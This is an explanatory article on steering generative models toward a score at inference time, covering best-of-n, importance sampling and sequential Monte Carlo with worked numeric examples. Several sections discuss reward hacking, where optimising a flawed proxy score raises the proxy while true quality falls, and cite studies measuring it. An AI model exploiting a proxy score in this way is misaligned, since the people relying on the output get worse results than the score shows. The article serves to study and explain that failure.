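# Steering generative models toward a score during generation, and how their outputs exploit the score

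## What does it mean to steer a model while it generates?

A generative model produces text, images, protein sequences or robot movements by sampling from a probability distribution. Training sets that distribution by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each output is. Steering changes what the trained model, called the base model, produces without changing its weights. A separate function gives each output a number, its score, and the sampling procedure favours outputs with high scores. Researchers also call this inference-time alignment or test-time steering, because it happens when the model is used rather than trained.

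The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* gives a very small-scale example. It steers TinyStories-33M, a text generator trained on short children's stories, toward higher scores from a second network that rates the sadness of a phrase between 0 and 1. Given a prompt about a prince coming home, the base model continued with a heavy bag of jewellery and an obliging king. With steering, the prince found a sad family sitting by the stove and had lost his treasure box for ever. The post shows one sample of each kind, which isn't enough to measure the effect.

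### Outputs built in steps

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. A program then draws one of them, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step, p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) and so on to the last token.

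A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a finished image remains. To train the model, a program adds noise to real images until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo each addition. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) used 100 denoising steps for its images. Diffusion models also exist for text and proteins.

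Both kinds of model therefore produce intermediate states, such as half a paragraph or a blurred picture. A program can pause at any of them, score the partial output, and decide whether to continue it. The simplest steering methods, however, score only finished outputs.

### Scores, proxies and true quality

Almost anything that maps an output to a number can serve as a score. Examples include a toxicity classifier, a physics simulation, and a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. An output's true quality, meaning how well it meets what people want, is usually slow or expensive to check, so the score serves as a proxy for it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where optimisation raises the proxy while true quality falls.

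To detect when a proxy score diverges from true quality, an experimenter needs a better measure of quality than the proxy. For text, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human judgements too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score of the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because a gold model has errors of its own, the design measures how far a proxy diverges from the gold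 model but not how far either diverges from human judgement.

For images, Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward, a model of human preferences between pictures, as the score. They checked the results with GenEval, a benchmark of how faithfully a picture follows its prompt. Generating four images with the model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score raised the GenEval result from 0.51 to 0.62. Selecting on a proxy can therefore improve a measure that was not used in the selection.

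Robotics allows a more controlled comparison. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into short sequences of arm movements. The model proposes several candidate movements. A simulator, called the verifier, predicts what each would do over the next five control steps and averages a safety score with a score for progress on the task. The researchers planted errors in the verifier, such as noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. They also kept an undisturbed copy of the simulator, which real deployments lack, and used it to rescore the winning movement. They measured true quality by this second score and by whether the robot finished its task without breaking a safety constraint. Because the researchers chose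 the error, they can attribute any gap between the two scores to it.

### The distribution that steering aims at

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that maximising expected score alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie, so the variety of the base model disappears. This would be a problem even if the score were perfect, because nobody wants a model that writes only the best poem.

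The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. It is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much likelier q makes them than p did. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A steering rule that confines the base model to half of its probability, and keeps the proportions within that half, costs log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

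Steering then looks for the distribution q that maximises

F(q) = (expected score under q) − (1/λ) × KL(q‖p).

The number λ is the steering strength. A large λ makes divergence cheap, so the score dominates; as λ approaches zero, the best choice approaches the base model itself. The solution is the tilted distribution:

π(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) exp(λ r(x)).

Here r(x) is the score. The formula multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of its scaled score, then normalises the results with the constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one.

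The proof takes two lines. Put π into the definition of KL divergence and expand the logarithm:

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − λ × (expected score under q) + log Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives F(q) = (1/λ) × (log Z − KL(q‖π)). Log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖π) is never negative and is zero only when q equals π. So π is the only maximiser of F, and the maximum is (log Z)/λ.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the result to work on information theory from the 1960s and 1970s. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats all inference-time methods as different ways of approximating this one distribution. Some papers multiply the score by λ, while several others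 divide it by a temperature, α or β, so that a small temperature means strong steering.

A model with only four possible outputs makes the arithmetic visible.

| Output | Base probability | Score | p × exp(score) | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 | 0.649 |

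At λ = 1 the fourth column adds up to Z = 3.428, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tilted probabilities. The mean score rises from 0.75 to 1.76, with a divergence from the base model of 0.53 nats. The objective F is therefore 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, which matches log Z, as the derivation requires. The base model has F = 0.75. Always producing D would give the full score of 3, but the divergence would be log 20, almost exactly 3 nats, leaving F close to zero. Doubling the strength to λ = 2 raises the mean score to 2.55 and more than triples the divergence, to 1.65 nats.

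The formula does not require r to be a good score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes two tilted distributions, one built from the true score and one from the proxy, and in practice a sampler can target only the proxy version. If D scores 3 only because of a mistake in the proxy, a perfect sampler at λ = 1 will still produce D almost six times as often as the base model did. Korbak and colleagues distinguish more generally between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the chosen one badly, and better sampling can fix only the second problem.

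### Why Z is out of reach

Z is easy to compute for four outputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. For images, the sum becomes an integral over every possible image.

Sampling token by token has the same problem. To draw even one token with its correct tilted probability, a program would need to average the exponentiated score over every possible continuation of each candidate token. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

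It is still easy to draw samples from the base model and to score a finished sample. Z also cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so in the example the tilted distribution favours C over B by 1.108 to 0.815 whatever the value of Z. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the practical task as approximating the tilted distribution with a finite number of base-model samples and score evaluations.

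### Best-of-n and importance sampling

Best-of-n, the simplest attempt at steering, generates n complete outputs independently, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact probabilities when no two outputs share a score. Let F(x) be the chance that a single base-model draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns x with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, since all n draws must score no higher than x and at least one must match its score.

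For the four outputs above and n = 4, this gives probabilities of 0.063, 0.347, 0.405 and 0.185. The mean score is 1.71 and the divergence is 0.57 nats. The tilted distribution at λ = 1 has a slightly higher mean score, 1.76, and a slightly lower divergence, 0.53 nats, as it must if it is the optimum. The loss from using the cruder method is small here.

Many papers report the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which often holds for long texts. In the four-output example, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true divergence is 0.57.

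Importance sampling, also called soft best-of-n in this setting, aims to sample from the tilted distribution itself. Like best-of-n, it generates n complete outputs and scores them all, but it then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of taking the maximum. Suppose four draws yield A, A, B and C. At λ = 1 their weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the procedure returns C with probability 0.61, B with 0.22 and A with 0.17. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly among the four, which is no steering, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

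The approximation is rough with few draws. D is missing from a set of four draws 81 per cent of the time, and the procedure can only select from the outputs drawn, so D can come out in at most 19 per cent of runs, although its tilted probability is 29 per cent. With 100 draws, D is missing less than 1 per cent of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the target and what the procedure produces shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Plain best-of-n has no such guarantee in general.

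The two procedures therefore respond differently to extra computation. In importance sampling, λ sets the target and n sets how closely the samples match it, so increasing n brings the outputs closer to a fixed distribution. Best-of-n has no λ, so n also sets the target, and increasing it strengthens the preference for high scores. In the example, going from 4 draws to 16 raises the probability of D from 0.19 to 0.56, so if D's score is a mistake, the extra computation makes that mistake more common in the outputs.

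Both procedures finish every candidate before they score any. If a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong in its second line, the model still generates the rest. The waste is worst when high-scoring outputs are rare. To study dangerous behaviour before deployment, Singhal and colleagues wanted toxic text from a diffusion model, but only 0.3 per cent of the base model's samples were toxic. At that rate, eight independent samples have about a 2 per cent chance of including any toxic text.

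*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, for large systems under fairly general conditions, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate importance sampling, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. A target 10 nats away requires roughly 22,000 complete outputs, and one 20 nats away requires nearly 500 million. Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats using best-of-n with n = 60,000, which is feasible in an experiment but hard to imagine for a service that answers questions all day.

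Other methods avoid generating so many full candidates. Gradient guidance shifts each step of a diffusion model in the direction that raises the score, which requires a differentiable score. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and with a KL penalty its ideal result is the same tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the weights fixed and needs no gradients. It scores unfinished candidates and replaces the poor ones with copies of the promising ones.

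## How does sequential Monte Carlo steer generation?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops N unfinished outputs, called particles, in parallel, and N stays fixed throughout. Singhal and colleagues used four particles in most of their image experiments and four or eight for text.

### Propose, weight, resample, repeat

At the start of each round, the program extends every particle by sampling one step, such as a token or a denoising step, from a proposal distribution q. In the simplest version, q is the base model, so this is ordinary generation.

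The program then updates each particle's weight, which starts at 1, by multiplying it by

wₜ = Gₜ × p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁).

Gₜ is the potential, a number that depends on how promising the partial output looks after step t. The fraction corrects for drawing tokens from the proposal q instead of the base model p. If q draws a token twice as often as p would, the fraction halves the weight of the particles that receive that token. When q is the base model, the fraction equals 1 and only the potential changes the weight.

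The program then resamples by drawing N new particles from the current N, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. It gives all the new particles the same weight. With ten particles, one with 30 per cent of the total weight is drawn three times on average, while one with 1 per cent usually disappears. The program then returns to the proposal step and continues until every output is complete. To return a single output, it draws one finished particle with probability proportional to its final weight.

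The copies start out identical, and only randomness in the later steps can separate them. A language model provides that randomness as long as the program samples tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) steers flow-matching models, which turn noise into a finished output along a path that the starting noise fully determines. Copies of a particle would therefore all arrive at the same result, so the method adds fresh noise along the way, with a correction that preserves the model's overall distribution.

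### Why a bad intermediate score cancels out

A potential scores an unfinished output based on a guess about how the output will end. Some methods score the diffusion model's preview of the finished image, and others train a network to make the prediction. SMC can tolerate poor guesses because of how the potentials are combined.

Let rₜ be the intermediate score after step t, let r be the score of the finished output, and write ψₜ for exp(λrₜ), with ψ₀ = 1. A common potential is the ratio of the new factor to the old one, Gₜ = ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁. At the last step T the final score takes the place of the guess, so the potential is exp(λr)/ψ_{T−1}. Along any complete path the potentials then multiply to

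(ψ₁ / 1) × (ψ₂ / ψ₁) × … × (exp(λr) / ψ_{T−1}) = exp(λr).

Each intermediate guess at the score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the guesses cancel. The corrections for the proposal multiply to p(x)/q(x). A particle that is never resampled therefore finishes with the weight p(x) exp(λr(x)) / q(x). Singhal and colleagues state more generally that the potentials can take any form as long as their product along a path equals exp(λr).

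Resampling does not change this result. Suppose one of N particles has weight W and all the weights add up to S. Resampling produces N × W/S copies of it on average, and each copy gets the average weight, S/N. The expected total weight on that partial output is therefore still W. Many programs set the new weights to 1 instead of S/N, which does not change their proportions.

So for any number of particles N, the average total weight on an output x is proportional to p(x) exp(λr(x)), as the tilted distribution requires. But the program uses each particle's share of the total weight in a single run, and that total varies from run to run. With one particle the share is always 1, so the procedure returns a draw from the proposal. As N grows, the weights in a run settle near their averages and the shares converge to the tilted distribution. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) prove this for their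 sampler in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, under regularity conditions but without assuming anything about the accuracy of the intermediate guesses.

The weights can also be used to estimate the normalising constant Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that the product of the mean weights from each round is an unbiased estimate of Z, whatever intermediate scores are used.

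A bad guess does not cancel if ψ is zero for a partial output that could still end well, because resampling deletes every particle that contains that partial output and later weights cannot restore it.

### A two-token example

As an example, a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2, and the second is a or b with equal probability. The exponentiated final scores are 1 for Aa, 1 for Ab, 4 for Ba and 8 for Bb. Multiplying them by the base probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2, gives the tilted distribution of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

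The ideal factor for a first token is its value V, the average exponentiated score of its completions. V(A) is 1, and V(B) is (4 + 8)/2 = 6.

The counts in this example are averages for a run with ten particles. The base model produces eight A and two B. With weights of 1 for each A and 6 for each B, the total weights are 8 and 12, so resampling leaves four A and six B. The second token splits them into two Aa, two Ab, three Ba and three Bb. The last potential is the final factor divided by the earlier one, which is 1, 1, 4/6 and 8/6 respectively. The total weights are then 2, 2, 2 and 4, exactly the target proportions.

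If the intermediate score puts B at 1.5 instead of 6, the B particles hold a total weight of only 3. Resampling then leaves 7.27 A particles and 2.73 B particles, which is far too few B. But the last potential now divides by 1.5 instead of 6, so it multiplies the weight of each surviving B particle by a factor four times as large.

| Output | Target | Particles, B at 6 | Last potential | Total weight | Particles, B at 1.5 | Last potential | Total weight |
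|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.64 | 1 | 3.64 |
| Ab | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.64 | 1 | 3.64 |
| Ba | 0.2 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.36 | 2.67 | 3.64 |
| Bb | 0.4 | 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.36 | 5.33 | 7.27 |

Both columns of total weights are proportional to the target. The estimates of Z also agree. Each is the product of the mean weights of the two rounds, which is 2 × 1 = 2 with the correct score and 1.1 × 1.82 ≈ 2 with the wrong one.

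These are averages, and the wrong score makes individual runs with ten particles less reliable. With B at 6, the population contains no B after the first resampling in 11 per cent of runs, nearly always because the model never drew one. With B at 1.5, this happens in 18 per cent of runs. In the average run with the wrong score, fewer than three particles carry 60 per cent of the final weight. Adding particles fixes both problems.

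Adding particles does not correct an error in the final score. If Bb should have a weight of 1 but the scoring function mistakenly gives it 8, the correct probabilities are 0.08 for Bb and 0.31 for each of the other three outputs. SMC will still converge to 0.4 for Bb as the number of particles grows.

Skipping the last weighted draw also changes the output distribution. In their main image comparison, Singhal and colleagues reported the highest-scoring particle of each run instead of drawing one by weight, which amounts to applying best-of-n after SMC. In the example with ten particles and the correct intermediate score, this rule returns Bb in about 85 per cent of runs, although its probability under the tilted distribution is 40 per cent.

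Some methods never divide out the earlier scores. In *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, the weight at every step is the exponential of the current sadness score, so the target is the base model tilted by the sum of all the scores along the way. In the two-token model, this rule would multiply the 6 for B by the later 4 or 8, and the output probabilities would converge to 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. This target can be reasonable if every sentence of a story should be sad. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes the rewards of partial texts in the target. But an error in a partial score is then an error in the target, and adding particles makes the samples match that flawed target more closely.

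### Proposals other than the base model

The correction factor lets a program propose from almost any distribution. Suppose the proposal in the two-token model draws A and B equally often. The correction factors are then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Five A particles, each with weight 1.6 × 1, have a total weight of 8, and five B particles, each with weight 0.4 × 6, have a total weight of 12, the same totals as before.

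The best proposal draws each option with probability proportional to its base probability times its value. It draws A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6, and every particle gets a weight of 2, so resampling is unnecessary. If the second step follows the same rule, each particle is an exact draw from the tilted distribution, and Wu and colleagues point out that one particle would be enough. In practice, the values can't be computed for the same reason that Z can't, so real proposals only approximate this one.

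*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of generation without the correction. The task was to continue "The Fed says" using no word longer than five letters. Token masking, a common technique, sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero before each draw. It allowed "mortg" and "infl" because neither fragment exceeds five letters, but the model then had no natural way to continue.

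Their remedy keeps the masked proposal but multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens. After "mortg", the base model puts most of its probability on an ending that the mask forbids, so the particle's weight drops sharply and resampling replaces it with a copy of a particle whose weight stayed higher. The corrected procedure has the same target distribution as sampling from the base model and discarding every text that breaks the rule, but it wastes much less computation.

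The choice of proposal affects how quickly SMC approaches the target. Lew and colleagues measured this on the task of generating a continuation that is likely under two prompts at once. One version proposed tokens from the first prompt and used the second prompt for the potential. The other combined both prompts in the proposal and corrected the weights. Both versions have the same target, so their estimates of log Z can be compared. On average, these estimates never exceed the true value, and they get closer to it as the sampling improves. Over ten runs at each population size, the combined proposal gave the higher estimates.

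### Potentials in Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues call their framework Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, after the mathematics of random processes that a product of potentials reweights. Because many sets of potentials satisfy the product condition, they treat the choice as a design decision and compare three. Counting steps forwards from the start of generation, although diffusion papers usually count down, the potentials before the last step are

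- difference: Gₜ = exp(λ(rₜ − rₜ₋₁))
- max: Gₜ = exp(λ × the highest of r₁, …, rₜ)
- sum: Gₜ = exp(λ(r₁ + … + rₜ)).

The product of the difference potentials telescopes, as shown above. For max and sum, the last potential is exp(λr) divided by the product of all the earlier ones, which makes the full product equal exp(λr).

The difference potential rewards improvement, so when the score has a ceiling, it can favor a weaker particle over one that has already reached the maximum. They report that ImageReward, the preference model in their image experiments, ranges from −2 to 2. A particle that reaches 2 early can't improve, so its later potentials are all 1. At λ = 10, a weaker particle that climbs from 1.5 to 1.8 has a potential of e³, about 20. If it is the only weak particle among four, it will probably take most of the places at the next resampling, even though its score is still lower.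 Over many runs this evens out, because the weak particle would rarely have survived the earlier rounds, but a user who generates one picture with four particles doesn't benefit from that average.

The max potential avoids this because it weights each particle by the best score it has reached so far. But it counts the same score again at every checkpoint. Suppose two particles hold steady at 1.0 and 0.8, with λ = 10. The tilted distribution favours the better one by a factor of e², or 7.4. Four intermediate checkpoints with the max potential favour it by a factor of e⁸, or nearly 3,000. The last potential would cancel the excess, but in a small population the 0.8 particle has almost certainly been eliminated by then. Steering a small population with the max potential is therefore much stronger than λ suggests. Consistent with this, Singhal and colleagues found that the max potential left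 less variety among the particles than the difference potential at the same λ.

The max potential also gave the best prompt fidelity. On the GenEval benchmark, averaged over all four particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.616 with the max potential, 0.578 with difference and 0.569 with sum. With eight particles, the order was the same, but the gap between max and difference was about half as large. The sum potential, which favours particles with a high running total, did worst on the smaller models. On the larger SDXL, it scored slightly higher than difference with four particles and slightly lower with eight.

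The sum potential's weakness is that it keeps counting the earliest scores, when the picture is mostly noise and the guesses are poor. Mark and colleagues used a modified sum that gives later checkpoints more influence. With five checkpoints, the last intermediate score counts five times as much as the first. They also warn that all three potentials favor high-scoring regions and may eliminate low-scoring ones early, even if the tilted distribution gives them some probability. To cover the whole distribution, they recommend starting with weak steering and increasing it gradually.

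A potential cannot add information that the intermediate score lacks. Mark and colleagues trained a model whose outputs form clusters around the corners of a high-dimensional cube and tried to steer 32 particles into one corner. When the score only showed whether a particle was in the right region, performance dropped once there were more clusters than particles. The 32 particles reached the right corner even in high dimensions when the score also measured how far away each particle was.

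### When to resample

A single denoising step changes an image very little, so Singhal and colleagues set the potential to 1 at most steps and resampled only at intervals. In image experiments with 100 denoising steps, they resampled after steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 and at the end. For text diffusion, they resampled 50 times per generation. Resampling at intervals gives the copies time to diverge and requires fewer calls to the scoring model.

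The position of the checkpoints also matters. In one comparison, with the difference potential and λ = 10, moving the intermediate checkpoints into the first 30 steps lowered the average GenEval score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.58 to 0.55. It also raised the variety of the images, measured by distances between their numerical representations, from 0.106 to 0.126. Independent images scored 0.51 with a variety of 0.295. Lowering λ to 2 kept variety at 0.205 or higher under both schedules, with a GenEval score of 0.56. On SDXL, the two schedules had almost the same GenEval score at λ = 10.

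For language models, a program can resample after every token or after a longer block, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use blocks. The program keeps multiplying each particle's weights together until it next resamples. If it never resamples, the result is importance sampling. In the two-token example, only two B particles would then be completed instead of six, with larger weights to compensate. Both methods converge to the same distribution as the number of particles grows, but resampling moves computation to the outputs with most of the target probability.

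A program can also use the weights to decide when to resample. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to one. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. After the first token in the example, eight weights of 1 and two of 6 give an effective sample size of 5. The usual rule, which Markovic-Voronov and colleagues follow, is to resample when this number drops below a threshold, which avoids needless resampling when the weights are nearly equal. Singhal and colleagues write the reverse in an appendix, that they skip resampling when the effective sample size is below half the number of particles. As written, that rule would prevent resampling when the weights are most unequal, so it may be a mistake in the text.

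Lew and colleagues changed how resampling works. Their program extends each unfinished particle in several independent ways, then cuts the enlarged population back to N without choosing the same candidate twice, adjusting the weights so that the guarantees still hold. This resembles beam search, a standard method that keeps the few most likely partial texts at each step, and takes about as much computation. Particles that begin with the same text also share the language model's stored computations, so the program processes that text only once.

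Beam search, by contrast, looks for the single most probable text, and a wider beam finds it more reliably. For "The Fed says", a wide beam produced the continuation "no", followed by the end of the text. LLaMA-7B gives this continuation a probability of about 8 in a million, which is more than it gives any particular long continuation, because the probability of long texts is divided among so many of them. More computation therefore makes beam search more likely to return odd, short texts, whereas it brings SMC closer to a typical text that satisfies the constraint.

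### From particle filters to steering

The algorithm is much older than its use in generative models. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues trace it to the particle filters of the early 1990s, which estimate a changing hidden state from noisy observations. A tracking program, for example, carries forward many guesses about an aircraft's position. Each radar reading supplies a potential, and the program copies the guesses that fit the reading. Because new evidence arrives at every step, the program doesn't need to predict the future.

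Steering often lacks such evidence. A rule about word length gives some information at each token, but a reward model's score may be unreliable until the answer is complete. Statisticians had already developed a technique for this, called twisting, which includes a forecast of later evidence in the intermediate weights. The factor ψ is such a twist, and its ideal form is the value V.

Two papers brought these ideas to current generative models in June 2023. Lew and colleagues applied SMC to language models, mainly for constraints that a program can check as the text grows. Wu and colleagues built the twisted diffusion sampler, which draws outputs that meet a condition, such as a protein that contains a given fragment. At each step, the sampler evaluates the condition on the model's current estimate of the clean output, shifts the proposal along the gradient of that value, and uses the weights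 to correct the errors these two steps introduce. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues trained networks to supply the twists for language tasks in which only the finished text has a score.

FK steering provides a common framework for these methods, in which the twisted diffusion sampler is SMC with a difference potential and a gradient-based proposal. This let Singhal and colleagues change the potential and the proposal separately. For example, proposing from the base model removes the need for gradients, so the method can also be used with text diffusion and non-differentiable scores. For language models, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) continued the work on constraints. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate the twist by generating trial continuations instead of training a network, and use it to decide whether to rewrite low-scoring duplicates.

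### Keeping only the best candidate

SVDD, introduced by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, is closely related to SMC but keeps a single state instead of a population. At each step, it draws M possible next states from the base model (the paper recommends an M between 5 and 20), estimates the value of each, keeps one and discards the rest. All the candidates at a step therefore come from the same state, whereas SMC compares particles with different histories and can carry several of them to the end.

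SVDD can choose among the candidates at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled values. With exact values and a large M, this samples from the tilted distribution. By default, Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so SVDD always keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value. Singhal and colleagues describe this setting as best-of-n at every step. In the two-token model with M = 10, this setting returns Bb in 89 per cent of runs.

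The more important difference appears when the intermediate score is wrong. SVDD carries no weights from one step to the next, so later steps cannot correct an early error. If B again has a score of 1.5 and SVDD chooses at random with a very large M, it picks B with probability 0.3/1.1, or 0.27, and then chooses correctly between Ba and Bb. The final probabilities are 0.36, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.18, and drawing more candidates brings them no closer to the target of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If the score for B were 0.9, just below that of A, the default setting would choose A whenever A was among the candidates. With ten candidates, A is almost always among them, and a larger M makes B even less likely to be chosen.

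## How can an unfinished output be scored?

The ideal forecast of how a partial output will turn out is the value V from the two-token example. For any step t, this value function is

Vₜ = average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's completions of x₁…xₜ.

Before the first step, V₀ is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over all outputs, which is the normalising constant Z. After the last step, only one output x remains, so V_T equals exp(λ r(x)).

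### What perfect values would allow

In the two-token example, exact values made a single particle enough. The same holds for outputs of any length if the program draws each step with probability

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × Vₜ / Vₜ₋₁.

These probabilities add up to one because Vₜ₋₁ is the average of Vₜ over the possible next steps. Multiplying them along a whole path cancels the intermediate values and leaves p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, the tilted distribution.

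Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, calculate how much harm wrong values can do to this one-particle sampler. Suppose that λ times the score always lies between −B and B, and that εₜ is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the logarithm of Vₜ. Then the probability of any set of outputs differs from its correct value by at most

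(e^{2B}/2) × √(ε₀² + ε₁² + … + ε_T²).

With B = 1 and an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the limit is 0.37. With B = 2 it is 2.7, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The image experiments in FK steering use λ = 10 and scores between −2 and 2, which corresponds to B = 20. The actual difference may be far smaller than this worst case, but the formula doesn't guarantee that at the strengths people use. SMC avoids this problem as the number of particles goes to infinity, because its later weights divide out the intermediate errors.

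Even exact values are hard to use in a diffusion model, because a denoising step has infinitely many outcomes and the program can't list them all as it could a language model's next tokens. Madhow and colleagues start from rejection sampling, which draws a next state from the base model, accepts it with probability Vₜ/e^B, and otherwise draws again. If typical values lie far below the ceiling e^B, this rejects nearly every draw. Their method learns a lower ceiling for each state and allows a small error when a value exceeds it. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it matched the alignment of best-of-n on a fixed prompt with 20 to 40 per cent fewer calls to the model.

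### Scoring the current guess

At every step, a diffusion model computes a guess at the clean output. Using the score of that guess as the intermediate score takes the least compute. Singhal and colleagues did this in all their experiments with ImageReward. It needs no training, and the only extra computation is one call to the scoring model per particle at each checkpoint.

The guess approximates the average of all the finished outputs the noisy state could lead to, and the score of an average can differ from the average score. Suppose an output is a single number that will end as −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the current guess is 0. If the score is x², the guess scores 0 although both endings score 1, and if the score is 1 − x², the guess scores 1 although both endings score 0. The score of the average equals the average score in general only when the score is linear in the output,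 and a neural network that rates pictures is far from linear.

Early guesses at the final image are the blurriest. When noise hides nearly everything, the same state might become an image with a dog on the left or one with a dog on the right, and the guess, which averages the two, shows a smear in both places. As the noise clears, fewer final images remain possible, and their average starts to look like one of them.

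Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, tested how well scores of the current guess predict which finished images will be good. They generated eight independent images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without resampling, and ranked the unfinished images by the ImageReward score of the current guess. They then measured what share of the images that eventually passed the GenEval test had ranked in the top four. Random ranking would give 50 per cent. The share was 53.7 per cent after 10 of 100 steps, 65.4 per cent after 40 and 67.9 per cent after 80. Even a perfect ranking would fall short of 100 per cent, because more than four images passed on some prompts. But the small gain after step 40 suggests that blur in the guess was no longer the main problem by then, and that much of the remaining error came from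 disagreement between ImageReward and GenEval, which a sharper guess cannot fix.

Scoring the average also ignores the exponential in the value function. Suppose the completions of a state score 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average score is 1, while (log V)/λ, which puts the value on the same scale, is 1.43 at λ = 1 and 1.93 at λ = 10. When steering is strong, a partial output's score should therefore be close to that of its best likely completion, and an average is too low for states whose final score is uncertain.

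### Completing the output several times

Halfway through generating a picture, a denoiser has a guess for every pixel, whereas a language model halfway through a sentence has probabilities only for the next token. A program can give the fragment to an ordinary scoring model, but "The acting was not" could continue with "convincing" or "the problem", and a model trained on finished texts has little basis for choosing between them. Zhao and colleagues note that, in general, sampling the next token correctly requires information about the whole text, which does not yet exist.

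The direct solution is to let the base model finish the text N times and average the exponentiated scores:

estimate of V = (1/N) × (exp(λ r(x¹)) + … + exp(λ r(xᴺ))).

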